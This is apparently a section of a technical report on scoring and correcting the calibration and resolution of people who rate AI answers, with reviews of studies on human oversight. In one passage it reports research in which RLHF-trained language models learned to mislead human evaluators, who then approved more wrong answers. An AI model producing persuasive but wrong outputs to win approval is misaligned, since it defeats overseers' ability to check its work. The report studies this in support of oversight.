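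The correction reduces bias but doesn't make the estimates much more precise. Siegert simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts with six possible values, where the true REL was 0.034 and the true RES 0.029. The standard estimates were too high by about 0.003 on average. Correction reduced this bias to about 0.001 for REL and less for RES. But the standard deviation of the REL estimates across samples was about 0.012 both before and after correction.

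Noise also makes the uncorrected terms overstate the gain from recalibration, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* calls an assessment based only on them misleading. Suppose a rater uses ten different numbers close to 0.7, four times each, and answers are right 70% of the time whatever the number. The true Brier score is about 0.21. If the analyst replaces each number with the share of its four answers that were right, the score on the same 40 answers falls to about 0.16. On new answers it rises to about 0.26, because the replacements are mostly noise.

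### Choosing the groups

Roelofs and colleagues compared methods on artificial data with a known calibration error, which they generated from curves fitted to the outputs of ten image classifiers. For all the binned measures, bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than bins of equal width. Classifiers are often very confident, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave the other bins with few cases and noisy estimates.

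Equal-count bins suit a classifier with thousands of different confidence values better than a person who says 0.8 for 20 of 50 answers. Dividing those 50 ratings into five bins of ten puts answers rated 0.8 in different bins, and the result depends on the arbitrary order in which the file lists them. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) names repeated values at the edges of bins as a typical cause of instability.

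Roelofs and colleagues also proposed the monotonic sweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the share of right answers never falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin. Its bias was about 30% smaller than that of the next-best method, a debiased estimator with equal-count bins. It led to the best choice of recalibration method for seven of ten classifiers, compared with three for ordinary ECE. The debiased estimator did better than the sweep when the classifier was perfectly calibrated.

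For Rater D, four bins break the rule because 80% of the answers rated 0.7 are right but only 70% of those rated 0.8 are. Three bins would split up answers with the same rating. Two bins follow the rule, with 65% right for the ratings of 0.6 and 0.7 and 75% right for 0.8 and 0.9. The ECE is then 0.05, half of what it was with four bins, because errors of 0.1 in opposite directions cancel in the lower bin.

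Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View …*, point out that computing ECE amounts to fitting a calibration curve to the test data, and that this curve can overfit like any other. They suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the diagram to part of the data and keeping the number of bins that best predicts the outcomes in the rest. In their experiments, smooth or isotonic curves were typically closer to the truth than bins.

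Dimitriadis and colleagues draw reliability diagrams with isotonic regression, the pooling method described earlier, and call the approach CORP. To show why it is needed, they plot 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and get drastically different diagrams. In their simulations, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than binning at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat and a very small number of bins did slightly better. This exception may matter for human raters, because raters with little resolution have nearly flat curves.

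For Rater D, isotonic regression pools the ratings of 0.7 and 0.8, 75% of which were right. The calibration error is 0.009 and the resolution is 0.014, close to the uncorrected values of REL and RES. The values would have been identical if the observed shares had risen steadily with the ratings. CORP therefore removes the need to choose bins but does not correct for noise, so its calibration error still tends to be above zero for a calibrated rater.

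Smooth calibration error avoids groups in another way. It multiplies each difference between outcome and rating by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the rating, and takes the largest average that any allowed choice of weights can produce. The weights must vary smoothly, meaning that the weights for two ratings can differ by no more than the ratings do. Chatterjee and Barber describe the close link between such measures and the distance from a set of ratings to the nearest perfectly calibrated set.

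For the rater who said 0.62 and 0.78, the smooth calibration error is only 0.013, although the ECE is 0.16. The weights for the two ratings can differ by at most 0.16, so the opposite errors nearly cancel. This smoothing is useful when raters use a slider, because the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 may be accidental. But the smooth calibration error is unreliable for an overseer who needs to know that answers rated 0.78 are wrong more often than those rated 0.62.

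### Subtracting the noise

Kumar and colleagues recommend a debiased estimator for squared calibration error that is the same as the Ferro–Fricker correction of REL. They proved that the standard estimator needs a number of samples proportional to B, the number of distinct ratings, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to √B. They also tested both on an image classifier by repeatedly drawing small samples from 7,000 images and comparing the estimates with the value for the full set. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with few samples or many distinct outputs.

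The correction works because the noise in different answers is independent. Each answer's difference is its outcome minus its rating. Squaring a group's average difference multiplies each answer's difference by itself as well as by the others, and the products of a difference with itself are never negative, so their noise adds up. When we multiply only the differences of two separate answers with the same rating, the noise averages out and leaves the squared calibration gap. The average over all such pairs is exactly the debiased estimate.

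Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE extends this idea to ratings that are all different. It sorts the ratings and multiplies each one's difference by its neighbour's. The result's average never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and is zero only for a perfectly calibrated rater. Without any assumptions about the ratings, they also guarantee that the result is within a certain margin of its average with 95% probability. With 50 ratings the margin is 0.43, which is useless for a quantity that can't be above 1. With 10,000 ratings it is 0.03. Typical errors are probably smaller than these margins, but the method is clearly meant for large datasets. An extension covers tied ratings.

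*V-ECE* (2026) deals with noise by using one part of the ratings to learn how to correct them and another part to measure how much the correction helps. A badly estimated correction can only lower the result, so noise no longer creates apparent miscalibration. For ECE, the first part only has to show whether a rating is too high or too low. Mistakes about the direction usually happen when a rating is nearly calibrated, so they have little effect on the result. With 50 ratings from one person, though, each half would have only 25, and the estimate could easily miss a real error.

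### Intervals and tests

A calibration score from a small sample should come with a measure of its uncertainty. For each stated value, the analyst can put an interval around the observed share of right answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods for small samples of yes-or-no outcomes and recommends the Wilson interval. For 8 right answers out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. All four of Rater D's stated values lie inside their intervals.

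A simple check for ECE or REL is to simulate a perfectly calibrated rater who gives the same ratings. The analyst draws an outcome for each rating, so that an answer rated 0.8 is right with probability 0.8, computes the score, and repeats this a thousand times. A calibrated rater with Rater D's ratings would have an average ECE of 0.10, the same as Rater D's actual score. The CORP software uses the same idea to draw consistency bands around the diagonal, which show how far a calibrated rater's curve might stray from it. It can also draw confidence bands around the estimated curve.

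The ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed ones, is less suitable. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found that its intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error is small. The bootstrap treats the noisy observed frequencies as if they were the true ones, so it simulates a miscalibrated rater even when the real rater is well calibrated. Sun and colleagues derived an interval from a debiased estimate of squared ECE. This interval includes zero if the data are compatible with perfect calibration. Their theory assumes a large sample in which the number of bins grows, so the interval is more useful for classifiers than for individual people.

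Even good methods need a lot of data to detect small miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues simulated tests that wrongly flag a calibrated classifier 5% of the time. With fewer than 500 cases, the tests reliably detected only miscalibration above 10 percentage points. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect miscalibration of 2 points.

### Fifty ratings on round numbers

Most of these methods have proved themselves on classifiers with thousands of test cases. For a person with 50 ratings on round numbers, the choice is different:

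| Method | Use with 50 round-number ratings |
|---|---|
| Equal-width or equal-count bins | Avoid if possible, and group by stated value |
| Monotonic sweep | Poor fit, because ties make the bins arbitrary |
| CORP diagram | Good for a graph with consistency bands |
| Ferro–Fricker correction | Good, if most values occur several times |
| Simulated calibrated rater | Good, works with any score |
| Smooth calibration error | Possible, mainly for sliders, but noisy |
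| rankECE | No advantage over the Ferro–Fricker correction when many ratings are tied |
| V-ECE | Too few ratings to split |
| Interval for squared ECE | Not dependable at this size |

If some values occur only once or twice, the analyst can merge them with their neighbours. The rule for merging should not depend on the outcomes, because the analyst could then try several groupings and pick the one that makes the rater look best.

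The most informative number at this sample size is often the average rating minus the share of right answers. It can be positive or negative and needs no bins, so noise doesn't bias it upwards. With 50 ratings and accuracy near 70%, its standard error is about 0.065, so a 95% interval extends about 0.13 either way. That is enough to detect serious overconfidence but not a difference of 0.05. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way takes about 320 ratings. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in this number, as they do for the rater who said 0.62 and 0.78.

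Measuring resolution takes at least as much data as measuring calibration, because an analyst needs enough wrong answers to see how well a rater can tell them from right ones. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 50 ratings cover only two or three wrong answers. Psychologists' measures of metacognitive efficiency, which adjust for how well a person performs the task, also need many trials per person.

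### Wrong truth labels

A larger sample doesn't correct for errors in the answer key. Suppose a rater says 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, but a random 5% of the key's labels are reversed. Only 90.5% of the rater's answers will be marked right, and the rater will look overconfident by 0.045 however many answers the analyst collects. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) addresses the case in which the only labels available are several unreliable ones. An organisation with a small budget can have a second expert recheck a random subset of the labels, which at least shows how common the errors are.

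When the outcome is a matter of opinion, extra labels can remove the need to group ratings. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*. If 100 people label the same pair of sentences, the analyst can compare a stated probability with the share of votes for that pair. This is expensive, so Jiang and colleagues asked two or three people to give a number for how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Five language models, from a randomly initialised baseline to the best calibrated, ranked in the same order with both kinds of labels. The method doesn't help with factual questions, because their answers are either right or wrong.

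### Pooling ratings from several people

Researchers can get more data by combining raters, as Steyvers and colleagues did to compute ECE for groups of participants. Twenty people with 50 ratings each provide 1,000 ratings. With ten categories and 70% accuracy, pooling these ratings reduces the expected ECE of perfectly calibrated raters from about 0.16 to 0.037.

When ratings are pooled, one person's errors can hide another's. Suppose two raters each say 0.80 for 20 answers. One is right about 19 of them and the other about 13. Together they are right about 32 of 40, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero even though each rater is off by 0.15. An overseer who relied on the pooled result would trust the second rater too much and recheck too many of the first rater's answers.

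The pooled figure is still the right one if the overseer never learns who gave a rating, because a rating given with 0.80 confidence then has an 80% chance of being correct. It is not suitable for deciding how much weight to give each person's ratings.

Pooling ratings can also create resolution that no individual rater has. If one rater says 0.9 for every answer and is right 90% of the time, and another says 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, the pooled ratings have a resolution of 0.0225. The overseer can learn from this which rater to trust more, but neither rater can tell their own right answers from wrong ones.

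A better summary is the average of each person's corrected REL. Its noise shrinks as the number of people grows, and one person's overconfidence no longer cancels another's underconfidence. For the two raters who said 0.80, the corrected values are 0.020 and 0.011, which average 0.015, while the corrected value for the pooled ratings is slightly negative. Averaging each person's uncorrected ECE doesn't work as well, because the bias is about the same for everyone and averaging doesn't remove it. For twenty calibrated people with 50 ratings each, the average would still be about 0.16.

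Pooled ratings are often less informative than the same number of independent ratings. If twenty people all rate the same 50 AI answers, there are 1,000 ratings but only 50 outcomes. If all twenty give every answer 0.7, the standard error of the share of answers that are right would be about 0.065, the same as for one person. A formula that assumes 1,000 independent outcomes would give 0.014. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands also assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. To measure the uncertainty of an average across people, the analyst should resample whole raters and whole answers instead of single ratings.

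### A reporting checklist

A report should show what the raters were judging, how much data there was and how much of each score could be noise. The table below lists what to include, with Rater D as the example. Publishing the individual ratings as well lets others try a different grouping.

| What to report | Rater D |
|---|---|
| Event and wording of the question | "How likely is it that the AI's answer is right?" |
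| Number of raters, answers and ratings | 1 rater, 40 answers, 40 ratings |
| Right and wrong answers | 28 right, 12 wrong |
| Source of the truth labels and their estimated error rate | Expert check, 5% of a rechecked sample wrong |
| Count and share right at each stated value, with intervals | 0.6: 5 of 10 (24% to 76%), and so on |
| Brier score, with UNC for comparison | 0.205, UNC 0.210 |
| Average rating minus share right, with an interval | +0.05 (−0.09 to +0.19) |
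| Grouping rule, and whether it was fixed in advance | By stated value, fixed in advance |
| ECE, and its average for a simulated calibrated rater | 0.10, simulated 0.10 |
| REL and RES, standard and corrected | REL 0.010 and −0.012, RES 0.015 and −0.001 |
| AUC, with its standard error | 0.62, standard error about 0.1 |
| Method of pooling, and the spread between raters | None, one rater |
| Data behind any claim about recalibration | No claim, no separate answers available |

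## What studies of people judging AI answers have found

Researchers have often asked people how sure they are after using an AI system, but they have rarely measured how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The main exception is a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which reports both ECE and AUC for lay people judging a language model's answers.

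### People's confidence and the model's own

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions. Some participants got four-option exam questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, with answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others got trivia questions with short answers by GPT-4o mini. For each question, they read the model's answer and explanation and stated the probability that the answer was right.

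The researchers also recorded each model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For exam questions, it was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the other three. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". The results for the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations were as follows:

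| Answers by | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People's AUCs are only a little better than chance. For example, suppose half of the answers are wrong, and the ratings of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread. If an expert rechecks the 20% of answers with the lowest ratings, about 61% of those will be wrong when the AUC is 0.59, and about 80% when it is 0.75. If the expert chose answers at random, about 50% would be wrong.

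The gap between the human and model AUCs may be slightly smaller than it looks. The AUC formula printed in the study gives no credit for ties, which are common when people use round numbers and rare for a model's probabilities. If the researchers' software followed that formula, the human AUCs are too low. But the researchers also name the Mann–Whitney statistic, which normally counts ties as half, so the printed formula may be a simplification.

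People were mainly overconfident when judging answers to exam questions, and less so for trivia. Steyvers and colleagues computed an "overconfidence error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and gives more weight to high confidence. It was 0.220 for GPT-3.5's exam answers and 0.229 for PaLM2's, but 0.084 for the trivia answers.

The researchers calculated AUC for each participant and averaged the results, but they calculated ECE for whole groups because 40 ratings per person were too few to calculate it individually. Pooling the ratings can hide individual participants' calibration errors.

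The choice of questions also affects the ECE. The researchers sampled questions roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the experiment had far more low-confidence answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o was right on 85% of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. Someone who had learned to expect 85% accuracy would be calibrated in ordinary use but overconfident by 22 percentage points in the experiment. AUC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers in this way, though the mix of easy and hard questions can still change it. GPT-4o's own AUC was 0.85 on the 5,000 questions and 0.78 on the 336.

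People who thought they knew a subject were hardly better than others at judging answers about it. Among those who read GPT-3.5's answers, the AUC was 0.600 for people who expected to score above 50% in the subject and 0.579 for the rest. The researchers found no good evidence that this difference was real, and the two groups' ECEs were almost the same.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

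In a second experiment, 179 other participants read answers that the researchers had varied in two ways. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

Confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should, but also with the length of the explanation, which didn't improve discrimination. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language models similarly judged dense answers with many references to be better, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

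These AUCs are even lower than in the first experiment, presumably because the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated wording that matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two happened to agree. For example, if GPT-3.5 had confidence of 0.65 or less in an answer, they kept the rating only if the participant had read "not sure". People's AUCs were then 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o. The ECEs were 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111, all lower than with the ordinary explanations.

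The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which inflates the result. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203. Another experiment, with 81 people and a different way of rewording the explanations, gave similar results.

People's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM2, just below the models' 52% and 47%. The matched wording helped them see which answers to doubt, but they didn't know which answer to choose instead.

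That is less of a problem for an overseer who only needs to know which answers an expert should recheck. But the improvement came from the model's confidence, and people's AUCs stayed below the model's in all three cases. An overseer who can see the model's confidence would do better to sort answers by it. Human ratings would still be worth collecting if they contained information that the model's confidence lacks, but comparing AUCs can't show whether they do.

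Giving people an AI's opinion can also do harm. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone.

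### Confidence after online research

The participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues were freelancers in the United Kingdom. They had much more time and could research each of their 48 questions online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. One group also received a list of AI-written research questions to help them check the answer. That group's final judgments were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the group without the list. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

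Participants became more confident after doing research even where the AI was wrong, which is a bad sign for calibration. If someone weighs evidence correctly, more evidence should on average lower the log odds they give to false claims. Participants' comments suggest this went wrong because many of them treated a failure to find contradicting information as support for the AI, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias.

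The results are better for resolution, because confidence rose less when the AI was wrong. The difference was 0.72 in log odds, or a factor of about two in the odds. Suppose a participant rates a right answer and a wrong answer both at 0.6, and research then multiplies the odds by six for the right answer and by three for the wrong one. The ratings become 0.90 and 0.82. The participant now rates the right answer higher, but is also more confident in the wrong one. This helps an overseer who compares ratings, but one who approves everything above 0.8 will now approve the wrong answer.

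The study reports neither AUC nor ECE, so it doesn't show how large either effect was. Participants' average confidence in the correct option rose too, but this is weak evidence of good judgment, because when an AI is right 75% of the time, people who become more confident in all of its answers will move towards the correct option on average. The AI was wrong on only twelve questions, so the results may depend heavily on those twelve.

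### Bowman and colleagues' figures from 2022

In an early experiment with one of Anthropic's chat models, Bowman and colleagues measured participants' confidence in their answers. The questions were either exam questions from MMLU or questions about a story too long to read in full in the time allowed. Participants first answered questions with the model's help, then answered different questions without it. They rated their confidence in their own final answers at one of five levels from 25% to 100%, so the ratings are closer to verdict confidence than to answer probability.

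| Task | Help | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | none | 54% | 57% | 6 |
| Exam questions | model | 80% | 75% | 12 |
| Timed reading | none | 38% | 49% | 17 |
| Timed reading | model | 75% | 77% | 7 |

The model's help made calibration worse on the exam questions and better on the reading questions, where people had been underconfident on their own. The calibration error here averages the gap over the five levels without weighting by the number of answers at each, so it isn't comparable with the ECEs above.

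Bowman and colleagues did not measure resolution, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures for the confidence-weighted votes. On the exam questions with the model's help, 84 of the 100 votes had the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those were right. The accuracy over all 100 was 78%, so about 10 of the other 16 were right. Splitting the votes into these two groups gives a Murphy resolution of about 0.005, out of a possible 0.17. An overseer who kept only the most confident votes would have reduced the error rate from 22% to 19%. For the reading questions, the same calculation gives a resolution of about 0.002.

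These estimates rest on very few low-confidence votes and apply only to the combined votes. The researchers multiplied participants' probabilities together, which pushed most votes to the maximum, so the individual ratings may have contained more information. Each task also had only four participants after the researchers excluded one unusually good performer.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. Participants were more likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most likely when they exchanged none. This suggests that many of them answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody spots an error in the model's reasoning. It stops helping once the model knows everything the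 person does.

### Paid evaluators and experts

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 freelance evaluators and ten programming students to rate the chance that an AI's output was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve. The freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and the students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

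The training made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. On the reading task, evaluators also gave more of the wrong answers a rating of 100%. In the version with the largest effect, they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

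These ratings can't show whether the evaluators were calibrated, because the bonuses encouraged exaggeration. For each program, a student earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the amounts were $4 and $2, and a rating of 50% always earned $2. If a verdict is right with probability q, full confidence pays 1 + 8q dollars on average and 75% confidence pays 2 + 2q. Full confidence pays more whenever q is above 1/6, so to maximize earnings, a student should always have claimed certainty. Wen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring rule was not proper and that the ratings aren't true probabilities.

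Expertise in a subject may not help people much in knowing when their ratings are correct. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports 384 expert ratings in which average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.58 for correct ratings and 3.46 for incorrect ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056, which could easily be chance. Among less experienced people, it was 0.095 across 2,530 ratings, which is clearly more than chance but too weak to be of much use. Neither group was judging AI answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about experts who do.

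Several other studies report average confidence and accuracy, which can show overconfidence but not whether people were more confident when they were right. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but their confidence rose from 67% to 78%. When they also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and confidence from 69% to 85%, so the gap between the two grew from 7 points to 15. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people were 80% confident in their checking on one problem but only 48% accurate. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 people, most of them experienced data annotators, judge AI answers and critiques, but published only average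 confidence and accuracy for each stage.

Resolution measures how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their incorrect ones, so comparing confidence across kinds of material doesn't measure it. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people judged the logic of online comments, and their confidence was similarly high whether or not a comment contained a fallacy. This doesn't prove that their confidence was uninformative, because a person who judges every comment correctly should be equally confident about both kinds.

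### Studies that report the two Murphy terms

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports both Murphy terms for people's probabilities, but people were judging whether a white blood cell was cancerous, not whether an AI answer was correct. The 300 novices judged images before and after practising with a classifier that was 94% accurate. In the group that saw the classifier's original, cautious probabilities, REL fell from 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in a final test without the AI. RES rose by about 0.010 from 0.058, but this was not clearly different from the changes in the other groups.

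Half of the cells were cancerous, so UNC was 0.25. Murphy's formula gives the group a Brier score of about 0.255 at first, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time, and about 0.223 at the end. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from better calibration.

Analyses of calibration and resolution are easier to find for language models than for the people who judge their answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports both terms for language models' assessments of their own performance. Anyone could compute the same terms from Steyvers and colleagues' public data with little work, but nobody seems to have published the results.

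Measuring calibration and resolution for individual people requires enough answers from each person. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people who had worked with or without an AI assistant and then took a six-question test. On average, people in every group underestimated their own scores. The AUC of their confidence in their answers was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI only, a difference that could be chance. But the researchers could calculate an AUC for only 401 people, because the others got everything right or everything wrong.

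### What may differ with newer models and harder work

The Steyvers, Recchia and Bowman studies used older models that were much weaker than today's. The overconfidence they found may not carry over to newer models, since a person who trusts nearly every answer becomes less overconfident as the model makes fewer errors. Poor discrimination between right and wrong answers seems more likely to persist, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence for this, using language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to give explanations that were less useful for judging whether their answers were right, especially when the answers were wrong.

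Zhu and colleagues also had 19 students judge maths answers, some with an explanation, and found no sign that the explanations helped. The students' verdicts were right 84% of the time without an explanation and 81% with one, a difference well within chance for about 150 verdicts of each kind. The students gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so there are no confidence ratings to score.

The confidence signal used to match the wording may also differ in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that they gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, so wording based on that number would nearly always be "sure". Results were better in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had an ECE of 0.069.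 Its Brier score was 0.103, well below the UNC of about 0.18, so its confidence must have had substantial resolution. Both studies used the confidence that models stated in their output, while Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, which may behave differently.

The choice of participants and questions also limits the findings. Most participants in the three main studies had no specialist knowledge of what they were judging, and the Steyvers study paid a flat fee, with no reward for accurate ratings. Nearly all the questions had short answers that could be marked right or wrong. An engineer reviewing a long code change in a familiar codebase knows more about the material than most of these participants did, and has more to check. None of these studies measured how well such an engineer's confidence separates good changes from bad ones.

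## Correcting confidence and training raters

People who judge AI answers are often overconfident, and their ratings only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones, a problem called weak resolution. An overseer can correct the overconfidence without the rater's help through recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which judgments given that probability have proved right. Recalibration can't fix weak resolution, because it adds no information about the answers. Training can help with either problem, but the training that helps with one has mostly failed to help with the other.

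### Fitting a map from stated to observed probability

Recalibration takes four steps:

1. Collect ratings of answers that an expert or an answer key has marked right or wrong.
2. Fit a map, which is a rule that turns each stated probability into an estimate of how often such answers are right.
3. Test the map on labelled answers that played no part in fitting it.
4. Apply the map to new ratings, and keep the stated numbers on file.

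The labelled answers should be a random sample of the kind of answers the rater will judge later. If the overseer labels only the answers that raters disagreed about, the sample will probably contain more errors than usual and the map will be too pessimistic.

The simplest correction replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers the rater got right at that confidence. Rater B's 0.95 becomes 0.90, and 0.80 becomes 0.40. Siegert notes that this method overfits when a rater uses nearly as many different values as there are cases, and mentions logistic regression as an alternative.

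A logistic map, known in machine learning as Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds of the stated probability, log(p/(1 − p)), by a number b and adds a number a. Changing a moves all the ratings up or down, while b pushes them apart if it is above 1 and together if it is below 1. For Rater B, a is −2.72 and b is 1.67, because the two ratings were too high and too close together. The map also covers values that Rater B has never used. For example, it would correctly turn 0.90 into 0.72 if the same pattern holds there. Ratings of 0 and 1 again need changing to something like 0.01 and 0.99 first.

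Isotonic regression, the pooling method from earlier sections, assumes only that higher ratings should never get lower frequencies. Here are the three maps for Rater D, who gave each of four ratings to ten answers:

| Stated | Frequency per value | Isotonic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

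The frequency map ranks answers rated 0.7 above those rated 0.8 because of a single extra right answer. The logistic map changes the stated numbers least, which is probably wise here, since Rater D's 40 ratings gave no good evidence of miscalibration.

### How many labels a map needs

A map fitted to too few labels can do more harm than good. Suppose that a rater says p, that a share f of such answers are right in the long run, and that the analyst has n labels for this value. Keeping the stated number adds (p − f)² to the expected Brier score. Replacing it with the observed share adds f(1 − f)/n instead, because of sampling noise. Replacement therefore pays if

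n > f(1 − f)/(p − f)²

When Rater B states 0.80 confidence, only 40% of the answers are right and the threshold is 1.5, so two labels are enough on average. When Rater B states 0.95, 90% are right and the threshold rises to 36, because a smaller error takes more labels to correct.

For a whole map, noise adds roughly f(1 − f)/N to the Brier score for each quantity that the analyst estimates from N labels. The table shows how many labels keep this cost down to 0.005 for a rater who uses ten different values and is right about 70% of the time:

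| Map | Quantities estimated | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift for all ratings | 1 | about 40 |
| Logistic | 2 | about 85 |
| Isotonic | between 3 and 10 | 120 to 420 |
| Frequency per value | 10 | 420 |

Isotonic regression needs fewer labels when the true curve is nearly flat, because it then pools most of the values. A loss of 0.005 is small compared with Rater B's REL of 0.0655, but it is half of what recalibration could gain for someone whose ratings are all off by 0.1. The logistic map needs few labels because it assumes a particular shape of curve. If the rater's errors have another shape, more labels won't fix the mismatch.

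The test in step 3 compares the Brier score before and after recalibration on the held-out answers, because the answers used for fitting would overstate the gain. If the map doesn't improve the held-out score, the overseer should keep the stated numbers. Siegert suggests the same for forecasts that score worse after recalibration.

This test needs labels too. On 100 held-out answers, Rater B's gain of 0.0655 would have a standard error of about 0.026, which is just small enough to make the gain convincing. For a rater whose ratings are all 0.1 too high, the gain is only 0.01, and an analyst needs about 340 held-out answers for the gain to be twice its standard error. An analyst with fewer labels can use cross-validation, which means dividing the labels into five parts, fitting the map on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. The analyst then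 fits the final map on all the labels.

### One map for everyone or one for each rater

Most overseers don't have hundreds of labels for each person. They can instead fit one map to everybody's ratings, which reduces noise but ignores differences between raters. Suppose raters who say 0.8 are right 70% of the time on average, and individual raters' true shares have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the pool is large, using its average for one person adds about 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score. Using the person's own observed share adds about 0.21/n, where n is the number of labels for that person's ratings of 0.8. So the person's own map is better only when n is more than 21.

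A weighted average of a person's own record and the pool's does better than either alone. In this example, the person's own record should get a weight of n/(n + 21), where n is the number of labels they gave at that confidence level, so someone with 20 labels at 0.8 gets roughly equal parts of each. If the overseer doesn't know who gave each rating, a pooled map is the only option.

### What no map can add

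A strictly increasing map keeps the order of the ratings, including the ties, so it can't change the AUC. It can't change Murphy's resolution either, because the answers stay in the same groups.

Maps that are not strictly increasing can change the AUC. On the same 40 answers, Rater D's AUC is 0.62 with the stated numbers, 0.63 after isotonic regression and 0.65 with the frequency map. These gains are probably noise, but changing the order is sometimes correct. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that forecasters who were 95% confident were right 90% of the time, while those who were 100% confident were right only 84% of the time. The drop appeared in all four experimental groups. For these forecasts, a map that puts 95% above 100% would improve the ranking.

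If a rater gives every answer the same confidence, any correction map turns that number into another single number, so resolution stays at zero. Adding random variation to the ratings wouldn't help either, because the variation would be unrelated to which answers are right.

When an analyst uses separate maps for different raters or subjects, the ratings can seem to gain resolution. Two raters from an earlier section each said 0.80 for 20 answers, but one was right on 19 and the other on 13. Separate maps change their ratings to 0.95 and 0.65, which raises the AUC over all 40 ratings from 0.5 to 0.73. Likewise, separate maps for history and law would turn a constant rater into a subject-average rater. In both cases the extra information comes from the analyst, who knows who gave the rating or what the question was about.

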